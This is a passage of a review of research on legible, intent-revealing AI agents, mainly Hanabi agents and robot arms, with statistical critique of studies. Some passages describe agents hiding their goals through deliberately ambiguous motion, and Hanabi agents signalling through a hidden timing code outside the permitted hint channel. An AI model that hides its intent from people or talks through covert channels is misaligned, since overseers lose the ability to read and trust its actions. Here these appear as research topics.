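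People also draw conclusions from the agent's pauses. *Emergence of Cooperative Impression* reports two further experiments with a rule-based agent whose pauses were modelled on human hesitation. The agent normally took 3.5 seconds to move, but it waited 7.5 seconds before a random hint and 9.5 seconds before a random discard. In the first experiment, 20 students played with this agent and with one that always took the same time. They thought the agent with varying pauses worried more. Only eight noticed the difference in timing, and those eight also rated the agent with varying pauses as cleverer and friendlier.

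Any variation in timing might have produced these impressions, so 15 of the students returned to compare the agent with one whose pauses varied at random. This time they knew that only the timing would differ. They rated the agent with meaningful pauses as cleverer and its intentions as easier to understand. Scores were nearly the same in both experiments, at 16.3 against 16.1 in the first and 16.1 against 16.0 in the second.

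This is a little surprising, because a player who realised that a 7.5-second wait came before a random hint could have stopped treating that hint as an invitation to play, which is the mistake that spoils games between Outer and Full. Perhaps too few people made the connection within two games. The samples were also too small to reliably detect a modest gain. The experiments show that well-placed pauses make an agent seem more thoughtful, but give no evidence that the pauses make it a better partner.

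### Natural cue or private code

Timing can convey more than doubt if both players agree on what each delay means. Eger and Gruss built agents for two-player Hanabi that instruct each other by timing alone. A 2018 competition for Hanabi programs allowed 40 milliseconds per move, which they divided into ten slots of 4 milliseconds. The first five slots mean "play your first card" through "play your fifth card", and the other five mean "discard" for the same cards. On its turn, an agent decodes its partner's delay, chooses an instruction for the partner, waits for the matching slot and then carries out the instruction it received.

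These agents averaged 19.4 points without giving a single hint. Many of their mistakes came from holding duplicate cards. If both hold a red 1, the first agent tells the second to play it. The second does, but the timing of that move also tells the first to play its own red 1, even though one is already on the table. In a more careful version, an agent that is about to play a card right after its partner has played one gives a random hint instead, if a token is available. Both agents ignore the hint's content and use it only to pass the turn. This version averaged 23.2 points and reached a perfect score in almost 40% of games. By comparison, two Full agents averaged 17.1 points, and the competition winner finished with 20.57.

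The channel was also reliable at 40 milliseconds per move. About 1.5% of messages went wrong, and agents that exchanged messages without errors scored no better. At 10 milliseconds per move, 47% went wrong and the careful version's score fell to 10.5 points.

Eger and Gruss discuss whether communicating through timing is cheating. In the rules, Bauza allows players to communicate only by giving hints, but also invites each group to set its own rules on communication. People use timing anyway, deliberately or not, and Eger and Gruss wanted to explore the channel, not to win a competition. Players can decide for themselves whether it is fair. For an agent that has to work with strangers, it matters more whether those strangers could understand the pause without instruction.

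People can learn a lot from a partner's pauses when the task gives those pauses meaning, as in the card game *The Mind*. Players must put down their cards in increasing order without communicating about them. Someone with a low card has reason to play it soon, so the longer a partner waits, the higher that partner's next card is likely to be. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) studied 150 people and several AI models in this game. A Bayesian inference strategy, which updates an estimate of the partner's belief from their timing, described the human players best and also fitted the most advanced models.

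One way to tell a natural cue from a code is to imagine swapping the meanings of two delays. Eger and Gruss could swap the delays for "play your first card" and "discard your fifth" without lowering the score, provided both agents knew about the change. Players of *The Mind* could not make a short wait stand for a high card unless they had agreed on it beforehand, because their waiting follows from the cards they hold. Hesitation in Hanabi is closer to the waiting in *The Mind*, since people tend to take longer over hard decisions. The artificial pauses in the Japanese experiments are a mixture, because the program did not need the extra time but paused where a person would have hesitated. A stranger therefore had some chance of reading them correctly.

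By this test, the timing agents use a private code as arbitrary as the hat code, and their high scores don't show how well they would play with people. Eger and Gruss do not claim that the agents would suit human partners, who could not perceive a difference of 4 milliseconds. They also imagine a slower version, in which waiting one minute means "play your leftmost card" and waiting two means "play the second". People could follow that, but only if someone had explained it before the game.

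## Other ways to make actions reveal intent

When a colleague reaches across a table, the direction of the hand soon suggests what they are reaching for, without any code or explanation. Robotics researchers want robots' actions to be as easy to read, so they treat legibility as a quantity that a program can calculate and increase. Like the Hanabi agent of Eger and colleagues, their programs have to predict what an observer will conclude from an action before choosing it.

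### A score for readable movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed the standard measure in 2013. An observer watches a robot arm move towards one of several objects and, at every moment, gives each object some probability of being the goal. Legibility is the average probability given to the true goal, with early moments counting for more. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, write it as an integral over time. For a few separate moments it becomes:

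legibility = sum of (weight × probability of the true goal) ÷ sum of the weights

Suppose that two cups stand close together and the observer estimates the probability that the arm is heading for the correct cup at three moments, with weights 3, 2 and 1. An arm that takes the direct path could be heading for either cup until the end, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the score is (1.5 + 1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.58. An arm that first swings out to the side of the correct cup produces probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and scores (2.4 + 1.8 + 1.0) ÷ 6 = 0.87. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.90. The gap is larger with the decreasing weights because the bent path shows which cup is correct while the observer still has time to use the information.

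A bend in the path can help reveal the goal, but it makes the movement slower and less predictable. An observer who already knows the goal expects the most efficient route, which is usually the shortest. Whether the bend is worthwhile depends on what the observer knows. A person who has just asked for the left cup learns nothing from the bend and has to wait longer.

Shi and colleagues therefore made legibility adjustable. Their program generates paths at any point on a scale from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (the most predictable path) to 1 (as legible as possible). In simulation, paths at the top of the scale were about as legible as those of an earlier method that can only maximise legibility, and the arm always reached its target. Paths at the bottom are useful against an opponent because they hide the goal for as long as possible. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* likewise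 uses the same models of the observer for deception as for cooperation, since they let an agent work out which actions would reveal its goal and which would hide it.

### Where the observer's probabilities come from

A robot can't look up what a person believes, so it has to calculate the probabilities from a model. Dragan and colleagues assume that the observer expects efficient movement. For each possible goal, the model compares the route so far, plus the cheapest way to finish, with the cheapest route from the start. The difference is the detour the robot would have made if that were its goal. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the formula, which amounts to:

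likelihood of the movement, given a goal = exp(−detour)

Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with how probable each goal was beforehand. Suppose both cups are 50 cm from the hand and equally likely, and each centimetre of detour divides the likelihood by e. After moving 20 cm straight towards the left cup, the hand is 30 cm from it and 30.5 cm from the right one. The detours are 0 and 0.5 cm, so the left cup has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62. If the hand had swung outwards over the same 20 cm, it might be 30.5 cm from the left cup and 32 cm from the right. The detours would then be 0.5 and 2 cm, so travelling an extra half a centimetre to the left cup would raise its probability to 0.82.

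The designer has to decide how much an observer infers from a small deviation, and that choice strongly affects the result. If a whole metre counted as one unit, the same outward swing would leave the observer at 50.4%, hardly better than a guess.

### Adding legibility to a learned policy

The same idea works for agents that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Many such agents learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward from taking it in the current situation, and they normally choose the action with the highest value. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, adjust these values so that actions that would mislead an observer become less attractive:

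adjusted value = Q-value + α × log(probability the observer gives to the agent's actual policy)

An agent can be made to reveal its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, by adding a term to each action's Q-value. The term is α times the natural logarithm of the probability that an observer assigns to the agent's actual policy after seeing the action. The logarithm is zero when the observer is certain of the right policy and negative otherwise, so the term penalizes the gap between the agent's policy and the one the observer infers, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 10 and leads the observer to assign the right policy a probability of 0.5, while another has a Q-value of 9.5 and leads to a probability of 0.9. With α at 0.5, the adjusted values are 9.65 and 9.45, so the agent takes the first action. With α at 1, they are 9.31 and 9.39, so it takes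 the second.

The model is a mirror because it assumes an observer that has the same structure as the agent, considers the same policies and knows how likely each one is to produce a given action. The designer therefore doesn't need to build a separate model of the observer. The mirror model also extends legibility to agents with no single destination, such as one that prefers a certain kind of terrain.

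Persiani and Hellström tested such an agent in simulated tunnels with obstacles and coloured patches. They trained one policy for each of four colours to walk on that colour as much as possible without hitting obstacles. The legible version also avoided the other colours, since stepping on them would suggest a different policy. Success in the table means getting through a tunnel without hitting an obstacle.

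| α | Legibility | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 87% |

Most of the gain in legibility comes by α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 5 adds only 0.03 to legibility but increases the failure rate from 5% to 13%. A designer would probably keep α at 1 or below, at least in this environment.

### Legible leaders in teams of programs

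Faria and colleagues used pairs of software agents to test whether a team gets more done when one member's actions are easier to interpret. One agent, the leader, knew the order in which the pair had to complete a series of objectives. The follower used Bayesian inference to work out each objective from the leader's actions. Half of the teams had a leader trained only to do the task well. The other half had a legible leader, whose reward was the probability that an observer would identify the true objective from its latest action. The legible leader learned with a partner that could already do the task well, so it could adapt its signals to a competent teammate.

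In the first task, the two agents collected six food items on a grid, and both had to be at an item to pick it up. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations of each kind of team on each of seven grid sizes, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, with the same starting positions for both kinds. Teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, the teams were nearly level, at 38 steps against 39 and 54 against 55. Followers of a legible leader also identified the next item sooner, by half a step to a full step on grids up to 8 × 8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones. The paper reports this difference as significant on every grid, although the p-value on the smallest was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

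In the second task, two hunters chased seven prey that ran away from them. On a 10 × 10 grid, the legible leader reduced the average time to catch all seven from about 113 steps to 90. On a 15 × 15 grid, the follower still recognised the next target sooner when the leader was legible, but teams needed about 135 steps with either kind of leader. On a 20 × 20 grid, the follower no longer recognised the target sooner, and teams took about 315 steps with either kind of leader. Faria and colleagues suggest that the prey had time to cluster while the legible leader was signalling its target, and that a leader who went straight for the prey prevented this.

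The 15 × 15 result is the most relevant to whether readable agents make better partners. The follower understood its leader faster, but the team did no better because the detours the leader took to show its intention used up the time saved. In Hanabi, no prey can escape while a player signals, but each hint uses up a token and a turn.

These teams also had an advantage that a team with a human follower would lack, because their follower interpreted the leader's actions using the kind of inference that the legible reward relies on. A person might miss the signal or mistake a wide detour for a fault.

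### Sharing control with a robot arm

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did run two studies with people, in *Legible Shared Autonomy*. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what the person wants and helps. The technique is meant for people with motor impairments, who can find steering tiring. The robot's movement can show which object it has inferred the user wants, though the robot has no goal of its own to reveal. Seeing this, the user can let go of the joystick if the inference is right or correct it early if it is wrong.

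Averaging over a whole path is no use here, since the robot can't know what the user will do next. Liu and colleagues instead score each small movement as the robot makes it:

legibility of a movement = log(its probability if a user wanted the inferred object) − log(its highest probability for any other object)

The robot multiplies this score by a weight, adds a measure of how close the movement brings it to the object, and picks the movement with the highest total. A weight of zero gives ordinary shared autonomy.

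In the first study, 20 people steered a dot across a screen towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. They did five trials with each of three weights, in random order and without knowing which weight was in use. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Afterwards they did one more trial with each weight and rated that weight out of 10.

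| | Weight 0 | Weight 5 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Rating for intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Rating for collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two targets, guessing would be right half the time, so people learned almost nothing from the ordinary robot's movement. The legible versions also significantly reduced the amount of steering. But the higher weight made the robot seem more intuitive without making it a better collaborator. Some participants found it too assertive and preferred the medium setting.

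The second study used a real robot arm and two small boxes 8 cm apart. Fifteen people did five trials with ordinary help and five with legible help. Legible help reduced their steering effort, measured as the average strength of the joystick input, by 27% and raised the rating for collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17. The average trial took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91) because the arm no longer took the shortest path. The extra time is probably worth it for someone who finds using a joystick hard work.

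People who rated the arm as intuitive also tended to rate the collaboration highly (r = 0.93). This correlation can't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that feeling understood is the main driver of good collaboration, because the same people gave both ratings straight after the same trial, and a general liking for the arm would raise both. The drop in effort is stronger evidence because it measures what people did.

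### A clear signal of the wrong goal

Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but mistaken, though they acknowledge that legible help could make such an error harder for the user to ignore. Their robot also takes more control as its confidence grows and the object gets nearer, which can reduce the user's share of the steering from 60% to 20%. A user who spots a confident mistake can therefore have less control with which to correct it.

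People also don't always correct the mistakes they notice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes, and to push it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. The arm was set to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its 64 attempts. It moved efficiently, legibly, or in a deliberately misleading way, first heading for holes it would not use. Each of the six combinations of success rate and movement style had ten participants.

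Participants were more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot, both when it moved legibly and when it moved efficiently, although the researchers had expected people to trust it and overlook its errors. They made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot and more often withheld necessary ones from the incompetent robot. Perhaps they gave up on a robot that kept failing, particularly as they had been told it was learning from their corrections and it never improved. People's responses to an error depended heavily on the robot's record, and a Hanabi player who has seen an agent give several poor hints may likewise stop acting on its good ones.

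### Implicature in Hanabi

A robot arm can bend its path by any amount to make its intention clear, but a Hanabi player has at most ten hints to choose from. Hints serve only to communicate, though, so giving a clear one requires no detour. The intentional agent's scoring can be seen as a crude legibility score, in which the observer draws one conclusion about each touched card (play, discard or keep) and the agent checks whether it matches the intended one.

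Liang and colleagues (2019) built another Hanabi agent around Grice's conversational implicatures. The agent chooses each hint based on what its partner will infer from that choice, and interprets the hints it receives in the same way. They compared it with a baseline based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

The most informative hint isn't always the best guide for a partner, as the position used earlier to illustrate the intentional agent shows. The red stack is at 1, the other stacks are empty, and the human holds red 2, blue 2, green 4, yellow 1 and white 5. If we treat the five cards separately and ignore the agent's own hand, the hint "rank 2" removes about 5.5 bits of uncertainty, because it identifies the rank of two cards. No other hint removes more than about 3.6 bits. A program that always chose the hint that removes the most uncertainty would give "rank 2", which the intentional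 agent rejects because of the blue 2.

Fukushima and colleagues report that, after playing, 41% of people paired with the implicature agent thought their teammate was human, compared with 24% of those paired with the baseline. The study had 246 completed surveys. If these were split about evenly between the two agents, the 17-point gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

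The meaning of this judgement is less clear. Most people still took the implicature agent for a machine. Those who took it for a human may have found its hints easy to act on, or may only have recognised a style of play. People can also mistake a program for a person because it makes human-like errors. The artificial pauses in the Japanese experiments made an agent seem cleverer but left the scores almost unchanged, so how well the pair played has to be measured separately from such impressions.

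Montes, Osman and Sierra concentrated instead on how an agent reads its partners. Their agent infers the motives behind its partners' actions by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to an explanation for it. It then uses those motives in its own decisions. They tested the agent successfully in Hanabi, but designed the method to be independent of the game. Like Osawa's self-recognition, the method needs a model of how the partner decides.

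### When the observer model is wrong

All of these methods replace a real person with an assumed one. The assumptions differ, and so do the people who would break them.

| Method | Assumed observer | A person who doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dragan's legibility score | Expects efficient movement towards one of a known set of goals | Can't see an obstacle, and takes a necessary detour for a signal |
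| Adjustable legibility (Shi and colleagues) | Judges by the arm's position and ignores its speed | Takes a slow approach for hesitation |
| Mirror agent | Considers the same policies as the agent | Has a different idea of what the agent might be doing |
| Legible team leader | Judges by the latest action alone | Remembers earlier actions and weighs them too |
| Legible shared autonomy | Reads the robot's movement as if a user had steered it | Expects a robot to move differently from a person |
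| Intentional Hanabi agent | Plays any touched card that could be playable | Waits for more certainty, or draws conclusions about untouched cards |

An agent's own legibility score can't reveal such a mismatch, because the score is calculated using the assumed observer. The mirror agent's legibility rose from 0.30 to 0.51, but this was for an observer that shares the agent's structure and list of policies. Shi and colleagues likewise used formulas to identify the most legible paths, and they plan to test them with people in future work. The shared-autonomy studies did involve people, so a poor observer model could have shown up as wrong answers or as people who kept steering.

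How much a mismatch matters depends on the task. Someone who misreads the start of an arm's movement can keep watching and change their mind, usually losing a few seconds. But a Hanabi player who misreads a hint may play a card at once and can't take it back.

The intentional agent rejects a hint if its model allows even one wrong play, which suits a game with such serious errors. A legibility score, by contrast, is an average, so an action that misleads a few observers can still score well if it is clear to the rest. When a person is more cautious than the agent's model predicts, the pair usually loses only a token and some time.

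The rule doesn't protect against reactions that the model leaves out. If the hint "red" leads a partner to conclude something about a card the hint didn't touch, as players who use the finesse might, the agent can't foresee the misplay. Learning the observer model from records of real people would help. Liu and colleagues mention that designers could set the parameters of their user model from demonstrations, and Eger and colleagues proposed much the same for responses to hints. Even then, the agent would learn how people respond on average, but its partner may be a beginner or an expert with firm conventions.

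## The 2017 experiment with 224 players

Eger and colleagues put Outer, Intentional and Full online and had people play Hanabi with them. They wanted to test whether people respond to hints the way an agent's model predicts, which simulations can't show. They expected people to score higher with an agent that chooses its hints by intent. They also wanted to know what would change if the agent interpreted the human's hints by intent too, as Full does.

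### How the experiment ran

Eger and colleagues recruited players through social media, the website BoardGameGeek and the Reddit forum r/boardgames. The game ran in a web browser. The screen showed the agent's cards at the top, the stacks in the middle and the player's hidden cards at the bottom, with past hints listed under each card. To give a hint, the player picked one of the agent's cards and clicked "Hint Color" or "Hint Rank".

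*Short introduction to the Hanabi User Interface*, an undated tutorial possibly written for a later study, describes what appears to be the same screen, on which each card shows only the hints that touched it. When the agent points out a player's 1s, for example, nothing marks the other cards as "not 1s". If the 2017 screen worked the same way, it drew attention to the touched cards, which are the ones Intentional predicts people will act on.

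The software randomly assigned each participant an agent for the first game: 79 people played with Outer, 73 with Intentional and 72 with Full. Nobody knew which agent they had or how it would behave. Each first game used one of five preset decks, chosen at random. Some deals are much harder than others, and using only five decks let the researchers account for this in their analysis.

After that game, participants answered questions about their experience with board games and with Hanabi, and about how recently they had played. They also rated how much they enjoyed playing with the agent, how good it was at the game and how intentional its play seemed. They could then play as many more games as they liked, each with a new shuffle and a newly drawn agent but no survey. The 224 people who finished at least one game played 1,211 in total, including 987 repeat games.

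Of these participants, 190 agreed to have their survey answers and game logs released. The project's web page, *Hanabi*, now offers over 2,000 logs from 240 players, along with the code for the agents and the interface. Anyone can replay a recorded game, take it over at any point and continue with a different agent.

### Scores in the first game

People scored higher on average with Intentional than with Outer. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, showed that the agent affected the score (p < 0.0001). This held after the researchers accounted for age, experience, how recently people had played and which deck they had. The researchers then compared each pair of agents using a Tukey test, which corrects for making several comparisons.

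| First-game comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional and Outer | Intentional higher | below 0.0001 |
| Intentional and Full | Intentional higher | 0.0295 |
| Full and Outer | inconclusive | 0.0715 |

Eger and colleagues call the difference between Full and Outer "weakly statistically significant". At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result does not establish that Full was better, nor does it establish that the two were equal. They still conclude that both new agents did significantly better than the baseline, which is true of Full only when the repeat games are included.

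Full's scores were unusually spread out, with a peak slightly higher than Intentional's but many much lower scores. This is probably because Full risks a misplay whenever it acts on its reading of a hint. In the released games, Fukushima and colleagues counted 917 misplays by Full and 686 by its human partners, while Intentional made three. A third misplay ended 61% of Full's games and 26% of Intentional's. The other games averaged 18.5 points with Full and 16.4 with Intentional, so Full did well with people as long as its guesses were right.

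The comparison between Intentional and Full is the cleanest in the experiment, because the two agents differ only in how they interpret the hints they receive. Full interprets hints by intent, which raised scores in simulation when the partner also gave hints by intent, but lowered them in people's first games. This is fair evidence that people don't give hints the way Full assumes, but the comparison doesn't test how an agent shows its own intentions.

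All of these comparisons use partial scoring. Under the strict rule, the averages in the released games are 12.1 points with Intentional, 7.2 with Full and 2.9 with Outer, which is the same order. However, participants may not have been playing by that rule. Eger and colleagues don't report what they told participants about scoring, and the tutorial describes it as one point for each card successfully played. A player who believes that would expect to keep their points after a third misplay, and so has good reason to gamble near the end of a game.

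### Scores over all games

When Eger and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,211 games, Full beat Outer (p < 0.0001) and no longer differed significantly from Intentional. As players got used to the agents and the interface, their scores with Full rose slightly and their scores with Outer fell. The researchers suggest that players came to expect intentional behaviour, which misled them when the next agent was Outer.

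This is plausible, since someone who has just had several good hints from Intentional will probably trust the next one too. But other things besides learning changed after the first game. The later games used random decks instead of the five preset ones, and only people who chose to continue played them. Someone who plays dozens of games with an unknown program is probably not a typical participant, and may have been better at working with Full from the start.

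The repeat games also provide less evidence about people in general than the same number of games by different people would, because one person's games share that person's skill and habits. A test that treats every game as independent can therefore make a result look more certain than it is. Eger and colleagues mention no adjustment for this.

Participation was very uneven in the released games, where two participants made 53% of all human plays and the median participant played only two games. The release is larger than the set analysed in 2017, so the imbalance may have been smaller in that set.

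Drawing a new agent for every game means that a strong player who stays for a hundred games will meet all three agents about equally often, so that player's skill doesn't favour any of them. But if this player has learned to exploit one agent's habits, the average will reflect that, and most people may never learn to do the same. The first games are better evidence of how people in general do with these agents, because each person counts once.

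### What players thought of the agents

To compare enjoyment, Eger and colleagues grouped participants into five-point score ranges and counted how many gave a rating of at least 3 out of 5. Among those who scored between 13 and 18, 10 of the 14 who played with Full gave such a rating (71%), compared with 7 of the 33 who played with Intentional (21%). On its own, a gap this wide would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.002 by Fisher's exact test). But the researchers compared many combinations of agent and score range, and the p-value after correcting for this was 0.0827. They found no significant difference in enjoyment between agents within any score range.

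One comparison across score ranges did reach significance. Of the 17 people who scored above 18 with Full, 15 (88%) gave a rating of at least 3, a much higher share than among those who scored 13 to 18 with Intentional. These groups differed in their scores as well as their agents, so the higher ratings may reflect people's enjoyment of doing well.

Grouping people by score also loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because the agent affects the score. Full's games often ended early, so people who reached 13 points with it may have been better players, or may have happened to give hints that it interpreted correctly. Either way, they had more reason to enjoy the game than a random group would.

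In NC State's news release *Making AI ‘Intentional’*, Martens made the much stronger claim that people found Full more fun and more intentional than any of the other programs. The paper supports "more fun" only in the comparisons above, and it doesn't compare how intentional each of the three agents seemed to players. That comparison could have shown whether people noticed the intent behind Intentional's hints.

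The paper reports that participants who rated their agent as more intentional also tended to enjoy it more (Kendall's τ = 0.45) and to rate its skill more highly (τ = 0.52), both with p < 0.0001. Kendall's τ depends on how often two people's ratings fall in the same order on both questions. Leaving ties aside, these values mean that the person who found their agent more intentional also enjoyed it more in about 73% of pairs, and rated its skill more highly in 76%.

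Eger and colleagues take this as further evidence that players prefer agents that act intentionally, but success in the game could produce the same pattern. Players learned their score before they filled in the survey, and those who had just scored 20 points may well have found the agent more fun, skilled and purposeful than those whose game collapsed after a few turns. People also differ in how generously they rate, which would push all three answers up or down together.

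A correlation among people who played with the same agent and had similar scores would rule out much of the effect of success, but the paper gives only the overall figures. In an online summary, Eger and colleagues write that people "prefer and perform better with" intentional agents, but the experiment supports the claim about performance far better than the one about preference.

### Was it the display of intent?

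Random assignment means the groups could differ in skill only by chance, and a p-value below 0.0001 makes chance a poor explanation for Intentional outperforming Outer. However, the paper counts only people who finished a game, so if one agent had driven frustrated players away, its worst results would be missing. The three groups are nearly equal in size, though, so this probably didn't happen on a large scale.

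The cause of the lead is less certain. Eger and colleagues argue that the result is evidence for intentional behaviour because Intentional and Outer share the same basic design. But the two agents differ in more than whether they convey intent, and the experiment tested each agent only as a whole.

One difference between the agents is that Outer sometimes discards at random, whereas Intentional tries to protect valuable cards. Protecting them keeps more points within reach, even if the human never considers the agent's intentions. No agent in the experiment combined Outer's hints with Intentional's discards, or the reverse, so the scores alone can't separate the effects of hints and discards.

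The team's project page, *Intentional AI for Hanabi*, reports that the agent does better with people but only about as well with another program. This partly answers the objection, because if Intentional were simply the stronger player, it should have done better with the program too. The result isn't decisive, because two Intentional agents also fail to act on each other's hints, which could have cancelled out a gain from better discards.

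Most of Intentional's lead probably came from its hints, judging by how the games ended. Of the released games, 82% of those with Outer ended on a third misplay, compared with 26% of those with Intentional. Neither agent misplays more than a handful of cards, so people made almost all of these mistakes. An agent's discards can lose valuable cards, but they seldom cause a person to play the wrong one. Among games that didn't end on a third misplay, the averages were close, at 15.9 points with Outer and 16.4 with Intentional. This comparison is limited to games in which people avoided that ending, but it suggests that discards didn't have a large effect.

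Even so, better hints can help in ways other than revealing intent. Fukushima and colleagues found that 59.3% of the cards Intentional's hints touched were playable, compared with 43.5% for Outer, so a person who plays whatever card the agent points at would misplay less often with Intentional. An agent doesn't need a model of its partner to give such hints. IGGI, the rule-based agent of Walton-Rivers and colleagues, looks for a playable card and names its rank or colour. In simulated games with other programs, 62.0% of the cards it touched were playable.

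Intentional shows its intentions largely by pointing at playable cards, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. A designer who wants people to score higher doesn't need to separate them, but the claim that people do better *because* they understand their partner depends on it. A habit of playing the cards that hints pointed to would have raised scores just as well, and the survey has no question that could distinguish this habit from an inference about the agent's purpose.

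The choice of baseline adds to the difficulty. Because people look for a purpose even in Outer's random hints, the experiment compared an agent that shows its intentions with one that regularly suggests intentions it doesn't have. An Outer that discarded a card instead of giving a random hint might have closed much of the gap without any reasoning about intent. Eger and his co-authors had good reason to choose Outer, a published agent and one of the more human-friendly ones available, but the size of Intentional's lead depends as much on Outer's hints as on Intentional's own.

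The interface may also have helped Intentional slightly. The standard rules forbid a player who holds all eight hint tokens from discarding, but the 2017 interface allowed it. Fukushima and colleagues counted 422 such discards by Intentional in 647 games, and one by Outer. Intentional makes these discards when it finds no hint worth giving. Under the standard rules, it would have had to give a hint anyway or risk playing a card, and some of those hints would have misled people.

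### A sample of keen players

The participants were between 18 and 64 years old, and most knew board games well, as one would expect from recruiting on board-game sites. When asked whether they considered themselves gamers, 152 said yes, 14 said no and 52 chose not to answer. On a four-point scale of how often they play board or card games, 148 picked the highest option.

Eger and colleagues do not consider the skewed sample a limitation, because they wanted to find out how the agents do with people who already know the rules of Hanabi, not to teach the game. This is reasonable up to a point, since a beginner who misunderstands what a hint is would make mistakes that have nothing to do with the agent.

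But frequent players, besides knowing the rules, are used to asking why a partner chose one hint over another. Intentional relies on this habit, and the same habit makes Outer's random hints misleading. A casual player who takes hints more literally might gain less from Intentional and lose less with Outer, so the gap between the agents could be smaller. It could also be larger if experienced players recover from poor hints more easily. Including experience in the analysis of variance doesn't settle this, because it adjusts for differences among the participants and can't show how people with little gaming experience would have played.

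## Measuring what hints convey beyond their literal content

People scored higher with Intentional than with Outer, but a score can't show whether a player got more out of a hint than it stated. The game records offer a more direct test. For every card a person played, a program can calculate how likely the play was to fail if the hints meant only what they stated, and then check whether it did fail. Fukushima and colleagues did this for the 2017 games and for several other sets of games. They call the result the convention gap:

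convention gap = average literal failure probability − share of plays that failed

Suppose people play 100 cards, each with a literal failure probability of 40%, and only 15 plays fail. The gap is then 25 percentage points.

### The literal failure probability

The calculation uses every card the player can see and every hint the player has received, including what a hint rules out for the cards it didn't touch. In an example from the paper, earlier hints have narrowed a card to red or blue, with a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. The partner's hand and the discard pile show one copy each of red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3.

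| Identity | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Playable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| blue 2 | 2 | 1 (on the stack) | 1 | no |
| blue 3 | 2 | 2 (one on the stack) | 0 | no |
| blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable: the red 2 and both blue 4s. The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. Such plays increase the gap if they succeed more than three times in eight.

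The player in this example drew the other four cards after the hints, so those cards don't affect the answer. Usually they do. If hints had identified one of them as the last unseen red 2, only seven copies would remain for the card in question and two would be playable, so the probability of failure would rise to 5/7. The full calculation therefore considers whole hands and weights each one by the number of ways to deal it from the unseen cards:

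literal failure probability = weight of the hands in which the played card fails ÷ weight of all possible hands

A shortcut that treats each card separately would have inflated the gap for human pairs by two percentage points.

### When the gap has to be zero

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the results they produce, such as which cards a hint touches.
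3. The player acts only on the record of the game, meaning the moves so far, their results and the cards in view.

Sensible partners break the second condition. To meet it, a partner could pick one of the player's five cards at random and toss a coin to decide whether to name its colour or its rank. Suppose this partner opens the game by pointing at a single card and saying it is red. The partner had a one in ten chance of giving this hint whether the card was a red 1 or a red 4, so the hint conveys nothing beyond the colour. Playing the card fails seven times in ten. A partner who prefers to point out playable cards is more likely to say "red" about a red 1 than about a red 4, so the same play fails less often.

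The proof extends this reasoning to a whole game. When a player is about to play a card, many orders of the deck may be consistent with what the player has seen so far. A fair shuffle makes all these orders equally likely at the start. The second condition makes the partner's recorded choices equally likely under each order, and the third condition does the same for the player's own choices, so by Bayes' rule the orders are still equally likely. The true chance of failure is the share of these orders in which the card doesn't fit, which is the literal failure probability. The player can't shift the average by choosing cards cleverly, because that choice also depends on the record.

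A gap that persists over many games therefore shows that at least one condition is false. If the shuffle was fair, either the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content or the player knew something that isn't in the record. The second is a real possibility when people play online, because the logs don't show whether players chatted or read something into each other's pauses.

Fukushima and colleagues also tested the result with simulated partners that meet all three conditions. Over 2.06 million plays, the gap was −0.01 percentage points, well within sampling error. They then replaced these partners with programs that hint playable cards. One test paired IGGI, the rule-based agent mentioned earlier, with a program that plays the newest card touched by the hint it has just received. The gap rose to 15.5 percentage points, although the second program has no model of its partner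 and doesn't infer why a hint was given. A positive gap is therefore evidence that a partner's choices were informative, but it doesn't show that the player worked out the partner's intentions.

### Human pairs and program pairs

The recorded games between people come from hanab.live, the online platform used by the convention-teaching community mentioned earlier. After removing bots and unfinished games, Fukushima and colleagues had 425 games played by 155 people. For comparison, they simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based programs. The mixed pairs come from the 2017 games, and the figures below cover only the human plays in them.

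| | Human pairs | People with the 2017 agents | Program pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted misplay rate | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Observed misplay rate | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Convention gap (percentage points) | +26.2 | +16.4 | −0.6 |
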